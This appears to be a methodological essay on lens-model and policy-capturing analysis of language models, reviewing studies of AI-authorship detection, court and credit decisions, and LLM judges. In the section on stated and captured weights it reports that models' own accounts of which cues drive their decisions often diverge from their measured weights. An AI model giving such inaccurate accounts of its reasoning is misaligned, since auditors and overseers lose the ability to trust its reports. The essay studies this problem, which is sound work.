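The table now also has columns for the predictions and residuals, and the correlations between columns give all the components. With ordinary least squares, the in-sample components should reproduce achievement exactly. If they don't, the two regressions probably used different cases, perhaps because the software dropped rows with missing values. Cross-validated components generally won't reproduce achievement exactly, so it makes sense to report both sets, as Laubrock did.

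Too many cues distort G as well as R_e and R_s. With 100 reviews and 99 cues, both regressions normally fit perfectly, so R_e and R_s are 1, no residuals remain, and G equals achievement whatever the model's real weights are. Shorter cue lists cause less distortion, but some of the agreement that should count toward C is still counted in the linear term.

The researcher can compute confidence intervals for the components by drawing whole hotels or articles at random with replacement and recalculating the components from each sample. This is repeated a thousand times or more. Laubrock warns that the intervals for the newspaper segments are probably still too narrow, because there are only 14 articles.

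### How many cases are enough

The standard error of a standardized weight is roughly

√((1 − R²) / ((n − k − 1)(1 − R_j²)))

Here R² is the squared fit of the regression, n is the number of independent cases, k is the number of cues, and R_j² is the share of this cue's variance that the other cues predict. Suppose that a study of hotel reviews has 15 cues and an R_s of .60, and that the other cues predict 30% of the variance of the cue in question. If its estimated weight is .20, the uncertainty depends on the number of reviews as follows:

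| Independent reviews | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | .12 | −.05 to .45 |
| 100 | .10 | −.01 to .41 |
| 400 | .05 | .10 to .30 |
| 1,600 | .02 | .15 to .25 |
| 10,000 | .01 | .18 to .22 |

The first row follows a common rule for studies of people. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) repeats the advice in Aiman-Smith and colleagues' 2002 tutorial to use at least five scenarios per cue. It also recommends repeating four or five scenarios to check reliability, which Karren and Barringer's 2002 review supports. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) reports a recommendation of at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues, as well as Cooksey's 1996 suggestion of 80 or 90. These numbers partly reflect human stamina, since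 most people manage 40 to 75 judgments an hour. They are too low to describe a single AI model precisely.

Small samples have misled researchers about how many cues people use. Beckstead reexamined a 1978 study in which seven livestock judges seemed to use about ten cues when they rated written descriptions of pigs, but only about one when they rated photographs. The researchers had counted a cue as used if its weight was statistically significant. Each judge had rated 128 descriptions but made only 16 ratings of photographs, and many cues were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions.

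Studies of AI models can easily include so many cases that very small weights are statistically significant. With 10,000 reviews, a weight of .02 is significant even though the cue accounts for less than 0.1% of the variance in the judgments. The size of a weight and its confidence interval are more useful than a count of significant cues.

An AI model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, so the number of independent cases limits what researchers can learn. Zhang and colleagues sent each model 24,000 requests, 48 for each of 500 scenarios. More requests about the same scenarios would measure the model's responses to them more precisely but reveal little about how it handles new ones.

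Grouped natural cases raise the same difficulty. With m cases per group, the variance of a weight grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ_xρ_z, where ρ_x and ρ_z are the shares of variance in the cue and in the residuals that lie between groups. Laubrock's 103 segments come from newspaper articles, with about seven segments per article. If both shares were .5, the factor would be about 2.6, and the 103 segments would estimate the weight only about as precisely as 40 independent ones. Segments from new articles would therefore improve the estimate more than further segments from the old ones.

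### Measuring a cue's importance

When cues are uncorrelated, the common measures of importance rank them in the same order. A cue's simple correlation with the judgments equals its standardized weight, and dropping the cue reduces R_s² by the square of that weight. In the earlier example of guests' satisfaction, the judge's weights were .2 for the staff and .8 for the room. Dropping the staff cue would lower R_s² by .04, and dropping the room cue would lower it by .64. The room is four times as important as the staff by weight and sixteen times by loss of fit, so a report has to state which measure it uses.

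Some studies convert the correlations into shares. In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) divided the absolute value of each cue's correlation by the sum of the absolute values for all cues. On paper cases, nurses and students gave a patient's temperature a median share of .15, compared with .05 in the statistical model of the patients' outcomes. These shares are easy to compare across judges, but they don't show whether a correlation is positive or negative. A model that treated long words as evidence that a review is fake could have the same share for that cue as one that treated them as evidence that the review is genuine.

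Standardized weights also depend on how much a cue varies in the sample. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues for the raw-score weight instead, which is the expected change in the judgment for a one-unit change in the cue. Suppose the standardized weight for street names is .4, the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the number of street names has a standard deviation of 2. The raw weight is .4 × 1.5 / 2 = .3, so each additional street name is associated with about 35% higher odds of "genuine", with the other cues held constant. Raw weights make it easier to compare samples in which a cue varies by different amounts, but they can't rank cues measured in different units, such as street names and words per sentence.

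## What lens-model studies of language models have found

Few studies have fitted the lens model, or just its judge side, to language models, and most of them appeared in 2026. Their tasks, cues and standards of comparison differ too much to show which cues language models generally use. But they show how some models misweight cues, and that models with nearly the same accuracy can weight cues very differently.

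### Authorship of chat messages

Laubrock used six freely available language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, to judge whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Students wrote 61 of the 300 messages. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239 on the same topics, with instructions to sound like someone in a private group chat. Laubrock cut every message to its first 25 words so that the models couldn't judge by length.

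In a separate experiment, people distinguished AI messages from human ones with an *AUC* of .82. This is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen AI message as more AI-like than a randomly chosen human one, so .50 is chance. But in pilot work, GPT-5.4 called at most 7% of its own messages AI-written with any of five prompts, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Opus's yes-or-no answers understate its ability, since its confidence ratings had AUCs of .69 to .90, depending on the prompt.

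Laubrock fitted the lens model for the six smaller models with 34 text properties as cues. On held-out messages, most of the post-trained models had a strongly negative G: −.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −.61 for Qwen3. Apertus had a G of −.57 after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of its post-training. Qwen3 already had a G of −.53 before post-training, while the other base models had values between −.28 and −.04.

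A negative G means that the model's cue weights, taken together, run opposite to how the cues relate to the correct answer. In this collection, the AI messages had more verbs and adverbs, longer sentences and a more varied vocabulary, while the students' messages had more adjectives, proper nouns and long words. The post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 and Apertus tended to answer "AI" when a message had long words, nouns and adjectives. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlation with the "AI" answer rose after post-training from −.04 to .24 for average word length and from −.06 to .27 for adjectives.

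Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI writing. Earlier assistants wrote formally and elaborately, and many texts about AI describe them that way, but current models write differently when they imitate a group chat. If this is right, the error will change with each generation of models. Familiarity with their own style is less likely to explain the error, because it would lead models to judge formal assistant prose to be human. The stereotype explanation doesn't fit OLMo 2, which after supervised fine-tuning had a G of .37 and judged the messages slightly better than its base version did.

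Values near −.6 are far below the range for people, perhaps partly because of the choice of texts. Laubrock's AI messages come from models told to sound casual, and such instructions can easily reverse a cue that is valid for AI writing in general. The negative values therefore don't show that the judging models would misjudge AI-written reports or news articles in the same way.

G also does not measure how much the 34 cues mattered to the answers, and Laubrock's lens analysis gives no values for R_s or C. With a G of −.58 and the cross-validated R_e of .40, the linear part of Gemma 3 12B's achievement is about −.23 if R_s is 1, and closer to zero if the cues explain little of the model's answers. Many of the cues also overlap. Long words, nouns and adjectives all go with a formal style, so the models may respond to formality or to something else that accompanies it. *Machine–human agreement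 in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reduces this overlap by combining 33 properties of student essays into components before regressing human and machine marks on them, but a component is harder to interpret than a single property.

### Hotel reviews

In the enlarged Chicago collection, half of the 1,600 hotel reviews are negative. Here post-training moved two of Laubrock's models in opposite directions:

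| Model | G before post-training | G after | Achievement before | Achievement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | .83 | .26 | .22 | .04 |
| Qwen3 8B | .17 | .53 | .03 | .24 |

Laubrock reports the answers' accuracy as the distance between the two classes in standard deviations. The correlations in the achievement columns are converted from that distance, assuming that the log-odds in each class are roughly normal with equal spread.

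A model can have a good G and still have low achievement. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had a G of .83, which is about average for people, but its achievement was .22, far below the roughly .4 that people reach without feedback. This is probably because the base models mostly responded to whether a review was positive or negative. They judged positive reviews to be more truthful, and this difference accounted for between 41% and 90% of the variance in their judgments. Relying on this cue didn't help with the task, because half of the reviews of each kind were fake.

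The cues couldn't capture this habit because Laubrock centered them within positive and negative reviews, so they don't correlate with whether a review is positive or negative. If favorability accounts for 90% of the variance in a model's raw judgments, the cues can explain at most the other 10%, so R_s can't exceed .32. G then describes how the model weights cues within only that small share of the variance.

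Post-training reduced the share due to favorability to between 2% and 32% in every model except OLMo 3 Think, where it was still 76%. The judgments didn't reliably improve. The finished models tended to call long reviews truthful, although length had a validity of only .03. They ignored first-person pronouns, which had a validity of −.33.

The models also became more alike. Among the five models that developers had post-trained mainly for conversation, the average correlation between two models' judgments of the same kind of review rose from .36 to .52. Agreement among several assistants about a review is therefore not strong evidence that they are right, because they may all be responding to the review's length.

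### Matching a court's weights

Researchers can also use an institution's past decisions as the criterion. *Whose Alignment?* (Weller and Barkett, 2026) does this to test whether language models weight cues as the institution does. This matters to organizations that automate their decisions, because a model may reach an organization's usual decision for reasons the organization would reject.

Weller and Barkett began with 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 yes-or-no cues on matters such as delay, access to counsel and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten models decided the cases from structured profiles. Weller and Barkett fitted a ridge logistic regression to the Court's decisions and another to each model's decisions, and compared the weights by their *cosine similarity*.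 This is the sum of the products of paired weights, divided by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. It is 1 if the two sets of weights are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For standardized, uncorrelated cues, the cosine of linear regression weights equals G, but the two can differ when cues correlate.

| Model | Cosine with the Court's weights |
|---|---|
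| GPT-5.4-mini | .84 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | .84 |
| GPT-5.4 | .82 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | .75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | .71 |
| Minimax M2.7 | .59 |
| Mistral Large | .08 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | .06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −.21 |

Neither price nor general benchmark scores explained this ranking, and changing the prompt could alter it. When the prompt described the Court's highly weighted cues as strong indicators and the others as moderate or weak ones, GPT-5.4-nano's cosine rose to about .70 and Claude Haiku 4.5's to about .63. In another condition, Weller and Barkett told each model how its weights differed from the Court's and asked it to correct itself. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's cosine about as much as the cue descriptions did, but lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's from .84 to .50.

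The cosine correlated at .85 with accuracy across the ten models and three prompt conditions. Part of this correlation is automatic, because better matching raises achievement when the other components stay the same. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model must weigh a case properly to decide it correctly.

A model could match the Court by recalling its published judgments, without weighing the cues. If it recognized every case and recalled the outcome, a regression on its answers would return exactly the Court's weights. Structured profiles probably make cases harder to recognize, but only new cases would rule out recognition.

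A smaller concern is that GPT-5.4-mini both coded the cues and was the best match. Making the same mistakes in both roles could have raised its cosine, but this can't explain the whole ranking, because Grok 4.1 Fast did equally well and GPT-5.4-nano, from the same developer as GPT-5.4-mini, came last.

The 45 cues also leave out much of the Court's reasoning. The regression fitted to its decisions had an AUC of .71, so a high cosine means agreement only with the part of the Court's practice that a weighted list of cues can reproduce.

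### Credit decisions and protected attributes

Weller and Barkett's second comparison used the German Credit Dataset, a standard set of 1,000 loan cases with 20 cues, each case labeled a good or bad risk. On a balanced sample of 600 cases, the cosines of five models ranged from −.25 to .06. GPT-5.4-mini, the best match for the Court, had a cosine of −.03, so its success with the Court didn't reflect a general ability to match institutions.

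The models' decisions were highly predictable from the cues, with AUCs between .91 and .94. A linear formula captured the models' rules well, but those rules were only weakly related to the labels. The models' accuracy was between 44% and 54%, compared with 71.5% for a regression fitted to the labels. Models with similar accuracy also behaved very differently. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5% of the applicants as good risks and had an accuracy of 52.5%, while GPT-5.4-mini rated 68% as good risks and had an accuracy of 48.3%.

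Some of the cues are attributes that anti-discrimination law protects. To measure reliance on them, Weller and Barkett scaled each set of weights to the same total length and calculated the share that fell on each attribute. The combined cue for marital status and sex had a share of .16 in the historical policy, and foreign-worker status had .13, about as much as housing or length of employment. The models' average shares were lower, at .08 and .11.

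When the prompt described the historical policy, the models moved closer to it on some ordinary financial cues. The average share for the applicant's checking account rose from .18 to .35, and the share for loan duration rose from .06 to .18. The share for marital status and sex stayed about the same, while the share for foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models, including from .15 to .03 in Claude Haiku 4.5. Weller and Barkett take this as a sign that the models resist the lender's reliance on protected attributes.

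The shares alone don't establish that the models resisted using the protected attributes. The shares have a fixed total, so when those of the checking account and the loan's duration rise, others must fall, whether or not the law protects those attributes. A better test would compare the protected attributes with housing and property, which had similar shares in the historical policy. If the shares of housing and property also failed to rise, the models were probably slow to adopt the policy's medium-sized weights. Weller and Barkett leave open whether the models resisted discriminating or couldn't adopt an arbitrary policy at all.

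The comparison also assumes that the labels record the lender's decisions. If they instead record whether the loans were repaid, the fitted weights describe which cues predict repayment, and it may be that no loan officer weighted the cues that way.

### Policy capturing without a criterion

Other researchers have estimated the weights that models give to cues without checking whether those weights are correct. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) regressed Gemini 2.0's scores for job candidates on the attributes in their profiles and obtained an R² of .90, which corresponds to an R_s of .95. Too little experience lowered a candidate's score the most. A skill far from the required one lowered the score by 0.7 points, and a close substitute lowered it by 0.3.

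People's R_s averages about .8. Gemini's high figure doesn't necessarily mean that it adds up attributes more faithfully than people do, because the candidates' profiles listed the same attributes that the regression used, as did the credit cases. In a hotel review or chat message, a model can respond to thousands of properties that nobody has measured.

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) applied policy capturing to language models' choices between hotel rooms. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight of price gives the amount the model would pay for that attribute in Hong Kong dollars, so a view and a higher floor can be compared on the same scale. The models would generally pay less for a harbor view or a higher floor than people in an earlier study would. No fact determines what a view is worth, so these differences are not errors.

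### Stated and captured weights

A model's account of how it weights cues can differ from the weights captured by regression, although asking the model is much easier. In the credit study, models labeled the importance of each cue as they decided. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but that cue had a small share of its captured weights. An auditor who trusted the labels would conclude that the model relied heavily on a protected attribute.

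A mismatch between the captured weights and the model's statement doesn't always mean that the statement is wrong, though Weller and Barkett call the captured weights the behavioral ground truth. If nearly all applicants have the same foreign-worker status, for example, that cue will get a small standardized weight even if the model would respond strongly to a change in it.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) tested more systematically whether language models' statements about their decisions matched their choices, using decisions about drugs, public policy and software. A statistical model of each language model's choices correctly predicted 78% to 83% of new ones, depending on the topic. The attribute that the language model named as decisive matched the decisive one in the statistical model in only 61% of cases. Agreement varied by model and topic, reaching 80% to 85%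 for GPT-5-mini on policy.

In these comparisons, the researchers had to infer the true weights. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) avoided much of this uncertainty by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose according to weights that the researchers had picked. Logistic regressions confirmed that the training had worked, since the weights estimated from the models' choices correlated at .84 and .87 with the targets. The weights that the models then reported correlated at .54 and .50 with the estimated ones. Reports from the untrained versions correlated at only .10 and −.01 with those same estimates, so the trained models weren't just guessing what a sensible person would value. Further training on examples of accurate reports made the models' reports more accurate.

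These correlations are high enough to show that the models had some access to their own weights, but too low for an audit to rely on the weights they report. With a correlation of .54, reported weights account for about 29% of the variance in captured weights. The models had also learned these weights through short, targeted training, and models may describe weights from ordinary training less well.

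Explanations of individual decisions have similar problems. In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) had seven language models assess the risk of rearrest from 113 transcripts of parole hearings. GPT-5 predicted rearrest better than a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 administrative variables, but its stated justifications didn't reliably explain its predictions. They would therefore be a poor basis for defending a parole board's decision.

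A model can also identify a cue correctly and still give it little weight. In their test of conflicting sources, Zhang and colleagues asked models about each cue directly, measured separately how much the cue changed the models' judgments, and found that the answers often didn't match the measured effects. The models' responses to cues also changed with how the prompt presented the information, so a report of weights that is accurate for one prompt may be wrong for another.

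### AI judges that supply their own cues

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two responses by other models is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 50,013 pairs of responses to estimate how much weight 21 such judges give to different attributes of a response. Each judge chose the better response in every pair. In separate requests, it also compared the two responses on 87 attributes, including clarity, factual accuracy and warmth, once in each order of presentation. If the two orders gave conflicting results, the study treated the attribute as undecided. It then used logistic regression to predict each judge's choices from that judge's own attribute comparisons.

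Each judge's captured weights were stable, but they differed between judges. Cao and colleagues fitted the weights on two halves of the data and corrected the correlation between the halves for the smaller samples, which gave reliabilities between .91 and .99. Two judges' weights correlated at .61 on average. Sampling error can't explain that difference, because simulated judges with identical weights correlated at .94. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to the correctness of the final answer.

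The reliability applies to the whole collection. Within individual sources, such as one set of summaries, the agreement between halves was below .5 in nine of 17 cases. An auditor who wanted to know how a judge weights summaries would need far more of them than the 4,000 pairs in the study, or would have to use fewer attributes.

Because the cues are the judge's own ratings, a weight in this study links one set of the judge's answers to another, not a property of the text to a choice. A judge that already favors a response may also rate it as clearer and more accurate. Clarity would then get a large weight even though the preference influenced the clarity rating.

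Cao and colleagues' data suggest that this kind of individual bias matters little for the overall fit. When they replaced each judge's ratings with the majority opinion of 19 judges, the regressions predicted the judge's choices almost as well (82.0% instead of 82.2%). If each judge had adjusted its ratings to fit its own choices, those ratings should have predicted the choices clearly better than the majority opinion did. The weights still differed between judges, with an average correlation of .58. This test would not detect a bias common to all the judges.

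The study also examines whether judges disagree because they rate attributes differently or weight them differently. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts. All 19 rated the second answer as more specific, and all 18 with a consistent opinion rated the first as more insightful. Across the collection, pairs of judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attributes on which both had reached a decision.

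That figure overstates how similar the judges' ratings are, because it covers only 22% of the possible comparisons. When comparisons were presented in only one order and weren't filtered for consistency, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, about the same as the 76.7% for overall choices. Judges also agreed less on some of the attributes that matter most. When they chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time. The judges do weight attributes differently, but differences in their ratings probably also account for a good share of the disagreement. In one test, replacing a judge's weights with another model's reduced the accuracy of the predictions by 2.3 percentage points, while replacing its ratings reduced it by 8.3, although the two changes weren't equal in size.

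Cao and colleagues then replaced the captured weights with weights fitted to reference labels, which came from people, other AI models or benchmarks. Average agreement with the labels on held-out pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Reweighting beat further training of the model for all four judges compared when there were 256 labels per source, but further training was better for three of the four when all the labels were used.

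Better weights may not explain all of the gain. The original choice came from one request, whereas the reweighted choice used 174 attribute comparisons, two for each attribute, so some random error would cancel out even if the weights stayed the same. To separate the two effects, an analyst could use bootstrapping, applying each judge's own captured weights to the same attribute comparisons and measuring how often the result agrees with the reference labels. Any further gain from switching to the fitted weights would be due to the weights.

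The right weights also depend on the source. Choosing the more verbose response agreed with the reference labels 79% of the time in one source and 27% in another. In Brunswik's terms, the ecological validity of verbosity was positive in the first source and negative in the second, so a judge with fixed weights will do badly on one of them.

### Comparing the three designs

| Study | Standard of comparison | Source of the cue values | Main open question |
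|---|---|---|---|
| Laubrock | The known origin of each text | A program that measures text properties | Do these properties affect the answers, or do they accompany others that do? |
| Weller and Barkett | A court's and a lender's records | AI coding of the cases, and fields in the loan data | Do similar weights reflect similar reasons? |
| Cao and colleagues | Reference labels, for the reweighting only | The judge's own ratings, or the majority's | Which properties of a response lead to the ratings? |

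Of the three designs, only Laubrock's can show that a model's weights are wrong, because its criterion doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Weller and Barkett's can show that a model departs from an institution, but departing from a discriminatory lender may be an improvement. Only Cao and colleagues' design can separate a judge's ratings of the attributes from the weights it gives them.

Combining the first and third designs would help explain the errors with the chat messages. Gemma 3 12B might rate a student's casual message as formal, or it might rate the style correctly and then treat formality as a sign of AI authorship. A researcher could ask the model to rate the formality of each message, then compare those ratings with the measured text properties and with the model's answers about authorship.

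Even that combination would show only that a model's answers track a cue. The researchers did not change one cue while keeping the rest of the case the same in any of these three analyses. Laubrock's models answered "AI" more often when a message had long words, but nobody has replaced those words with short ones to see whether the answers change.

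## Correlated cues and changing samples

In Laubrock's chat messages, long words, nouns and adjectives tended to occur together. When cues overlap like this, a regression has little information about how to divide the weight among them, and the weights it estimates can change with the sample. The weights therefore depend on the cases as well as the judge.

### Two judges that look alike

Suppose word count and sentence count correlate at .95 in a set of hotel reviews. If one model rates the reviews by word count alone and another by sentence count alone, their ratings also correlate at .95. If word count has a validity of .50, and sentence count is informative only because it correlates with word count, the two models' achievements are .50 and about .48. Neither their accuracy nor their agreement would show that they follow different rules. In another collection, sentence length might vary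 so much that the two counts are uncorrelated. The models' ratings would then be uncorrelated too, and the sentence-count model's achievement would fall to zero.

In principle, a regression on both word count and sentence count can distinguish these models, even when the counts correlate at .95. If each model followed its rule exactly, the count it uses would have a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. But a real model's answers also depend on things that aren't on the list, which makes the weights uncertain. Each count predicts .95², or about 90%, of the other's variance, so by the earlier formula for the standard error, the sampling variance of each weight is about ten times what it would be if the cues were uncorrelated.

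With an R_s of .80 and 400 reviews, the standard error of each weight is .03 if the word and sentence counts are uncorrelated and .10 if they correlate at .95. At the higher correlation, if the true weights are .80 for word count and 0 for sentence count, the 95% intervals would typically run from about .61 to .99 and from −.19 to .19. Reducing the standard error to .03 would take about 4,000 reviews. A sample that overstates the weight of word count usually understates that of sentence count by a similar amount, so the sum of the two weights still has a standard error of only .03.

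More data doesn't remove the effect of coding errors, and the effect is much worse when cues are strongly correlated. In the earlier example of two cues correlated at .50, a coding reliability of .64 gave the ignored cue a weight of .11. If the cues correlate at .95, even a reliability of .90 splits the weight almost equally, with .49 for the cue the model uses and .51 for the one it ignores.

Standardized weights can change with the sample even when the model follows a fixed linear rule and the analyst measures everything without error. For example, a model might add a review's standardized word and sentence counts. Its standardized weights are .71 each if the counts are uncorrelated but .51 each if they correlate at .95, because the correlation makes the sum vary more from review to review.

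### When cosine similarity equals G

Weller and Barkett compared weights by their cosine similarity, whereas the lens model equation uses G. For two judges with weights β_a and β_b,

cosine = β_a′β_b / √(β_a′β_a · β_b′β_b)

The formula for G is the cosine formula with Σ, the covariance matrix of the cues, placed between each pair of weight vectors. If the cues are uncorrelated and have equal variances, Σ is a constant times the identity matrix and cancels out, so G equals the cosine. Standardizing the cues makes their variances equal but doesn't change their correlations. For the word-count and sentence-count models, the cosine is 0 and G is .95.

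The cosine can also be larger than G. Suppose one judge has weights of 1 and −.8 and another has 1 and −1.2. Their cosine is .98, but G is only .43 if the cues correlate at .95. Each judge subtracts one cue from the other, which cancels most of the prediction, and what remains depends on the small difference between the judges' weights.

For standardized cues, the cosine between two linear judges' weights equals the G they would have if the cues were uncorrelated. This makes it more relevant than G for predicting whether the judges will still agree after the correlations change, while G shows whether their linear rules agree on cases like those in the sample. But correlated cues make the estimated weights noisy, which lowers the cosine. For example, two judges with identical rules might judge 1,000 cases using 20 cues that come in ten pairs, with the cues in each pair correlated at .95. If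 R_s is .80 and the residuals are independent, the estimated cosine would be about .90, compared with .99 for uncorrelated cues. A researcher can allow for this by simulating judges with identical weights on the real cases, as Cao and colleagues did in their study of AI judges.

A low cosine is thus ambiguous unless the study also reports the correlations among the cues. Weller and Barkett acknowledge that their method misses interactions and cues they did not code, but they don't list correlated cues as a limitation. In their credit study, though, the low cosines probably reflect low agreement (G). GPT-5.4-nano rated about half of the applicants as good risks, and the reported AUCs imply an R_e of roughly .47 and an R_s of roughly .75. If G had been .90, the model's achievement would have been about .32 and its accuracy about 66%. Its accuracy was 44%, so G must have been low too, unless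 the residual agreement was strongly negative.

The court study's cosines are harder to interpret. They rose with accuracy, so they aren't mostly noise, but a moderate value such as Minimax M2.7's .59 could mean that the model weighted the cases differently or that it relied on close substitutes for the Court's cues. Reporting G next to each cosine would distinguish these explanations. Weller and Barkett's secondary measures include a similar one, a case-by-case correlation between the probabilities of a positive decision.

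### How ridge regression and Shapley values share credit

Weller and Barkett fitted their weights with a ridge penalty, which affects the cosine directly. The penalty here is λ times the sum of the squared weights, added to the average squared residual. Two weights of .5 add less to that sum than weights of 1 and 0, which is why ridge regression spreads weight among overlapping cues. For the models that follow their word-count and sentence-count rules exactly, the results are as follows:

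| Penalty (λ) | Weight of the cue the model uses | Weight of the cue it ignores | Cosine between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| .01 | .91 | .08 | .18 |
| .1 | .64 | .31 | .78 |
| 1 | .35 | .31 | .99 |

The models are the same in every row, but an analyst who chose a penalty of 1 would conclude that they weight the cues almost identically. Analysts often choose the penalty that best predicts held-out answers. This doesn't make the weights more accurate, because a cue the model ignores predicts the answers nearly as well if it correlates at .95 with a cue the model uses. A study that reports cosines of ridge weights should state the penalty and show how much the cosines change with it.

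Sometimes the coding creates correlated cues. Weller and Barkett turned each category of an attribute into its own yes-or-no column. Housing, for example, might become "owns", "rents" and "lives rent-free". Every applicant has exactly one of these, so any column can be calculated from the other two. If the analyst keeps all three, ordinary regression has no unique solution. Ridge regression does, but the penalty partly determines how the weight is divided among the columns.

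*Shapley values*, which come from cooperative game theory, are another way to divide credit among cues. The analyst adds the cues to a regression in every possible order, records how much each one raises R² when it enters, and averages over the orders. The average form of *dominance analysis* gives the same shares. For the word-count model, word count raises R² by 1 if it enters first and by .0975 if it enters second, which averages to .55. Sentence count raises R² by .9025 if it enters first and by 0 if it enters second, which averages to .45, so it gets 45% of the credit even though the model ignores it.

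The calculation is correct. The shares describe how well the cues predict the judgments, and sentence count predicts them well. But it would be wrong to call sentence count "45% of the model's decision."

SHAP, a popular method for explaining single predictions, applies the same averaging to the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output. It must fill in values for the cues that have not yet entered. The *marginal* version ignores the known cues when filling in these values, and it gives sentence count no credit in this example. The *conditional* version fills in values that usually accompany the known ones. For a review whose word and sentence counts are both two standard deviations above average, it credits 1.05 to word count and .95 to sentence count. The marginal version is better at finding cues that the model uses, but it tests the model on combinations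 that may never occur, such as a 300-word review with the full stops removed from 40 sentences.

### Suppressor cues

A cue can have a large weight in the best linear formula even though it has no relation to the criterion. Suppose that a review's warmth is the sum of two independent parts with equal variances, the guest's satisfaction and the guest's general effusiveness, and that the number of exclamation marks reflects only the effusiveness. The validity for predicting satisfaction is then .71 for warmth and zero for exclamation marks. Subtracting effusiveness from warmth leaves satisfaction, so the best linear formula uses both cues, with standardized weights of 1.41 and −1.00, and predicts satisfaction perfectly. Statisticians call a cue like the exclamation marks a *suppressor* because it removes irrelevant variation from another cue.

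*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warned brain researchers about such cues. Many researchers treated a classifier's large weights as a sign that the corresponding brain regions were involved in a task. In one constructed example, the signal from one measurement channel correlates with the task at .83 and the signal from another at .04. The best linear combination of the two correlates at .92, and it gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. A surgeon who used these weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

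The weight of a suppressor depends on the sample. In a collection of reviews where exclamation marks were unrelated to effusiveness, their best weight would become zero, while their validity would remain zero. The environment's weights can therefore change even when every cue's validity stays the same, so a judge who matched the old collection well can match the new one poorly.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since typical blood pressure depends on age, a model may need a patient's age to tell whether a reading is unusual. The paper points out that a model can also give weight to a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from another cue. In Weller and Barkett's comparison of protected attributes in credit decisions, a smaller share for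 foreign-worker status could therefore mean that a model discriminates less, or that it corrects less for the way foreign-worker status affects financial cues.

### What explanation methods do with suppressors

Common explanation methods usually assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the results of a range of methods for a simple task with one informative cue and one suppressor. Both versions of SHAP assign importance to the suppressor, and so does *permutation importance*, the drop in performance when the analyst shuffles a cue's values across cases. By the paper's formulas, the suppressor's permutation importance can easily be a quarter of the informative cue's.

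Shapley shares of R² depend on the method of calculation. In the review example, warmth alone gives an R² of .50, exclamation marks alone give 0, and both together give 1. If the analyst fits a new regression for each set of cues, the shares are .75 for warmth and .25 for exclamation marks. If the analyst instead multiplies each cue's weight in the full regression by that cue's correlation with the criterion, the shares are 1 and 0.

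Wilming and colleagues count it as a false result when a method credits a suppressor, because they define an important cue as one statistically associated with the criterion. This definition suits someone who wants to know what indicates a satisfied guest, but not someone who wants to know what a model uses. When the analyst adds exclamation marks to a review without changing its warmth score, the model's estimate falls, so the model uses exclamation marks.

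The result also depends on whether we change a cue in the text or change its cause in the world. If a guest had been in a more effusive mood, both the warmth and the number of exclamation marks would have risen, and the model's estimate would have stayed the same. The two kinds of change can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

To avoid crediting suppressors, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with each cue's covariance with the model's output, which they call the *activation pattern*. For standardized cues, it is proportional to the simple correlation between the cue and the output, one of the two classical measures of cue utilization. The correlation and the regression weight give opposite answers in the two review examples:

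| Cue and model | Regression weight | Correlation with the output | Does the model use the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence count, in the word-count model | 0 | .95 | No |
| Exclamation marks, in the satisfaction model | −1.00 | 0 | Yes |

The regression weight is right both times, but only because these models are exactly linear and the analyst has measured every relevant cue without error. With real models, the simple correlation is easier to estimate, but it shows only how closely the model's judgments track a cue. The regression weight comes closer to measuring how much the model uses the cue, but it is more easily distorted when those conditions don't hold. A study should report both, because a large difference between them shows which cues need a closer look.

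This choice can also change comparisons inside a network. Laubrock compared two directions in the internal states of a model that had been fine-tuned on news texts. The model's answers to chat messages varied along one, and the other separated AI-written from human news. The cosine between them was .85 when both directions were differences between group averages. It fell to .50 when the answer direction came from ridge regression, and to between .28 and .36 when the news direction came from a probe's weights. Since 95% of random directions gave a cosine below .43, the result could look strong or unremarkable depending on the estimator, and Laubrock drew no conclusion from it.

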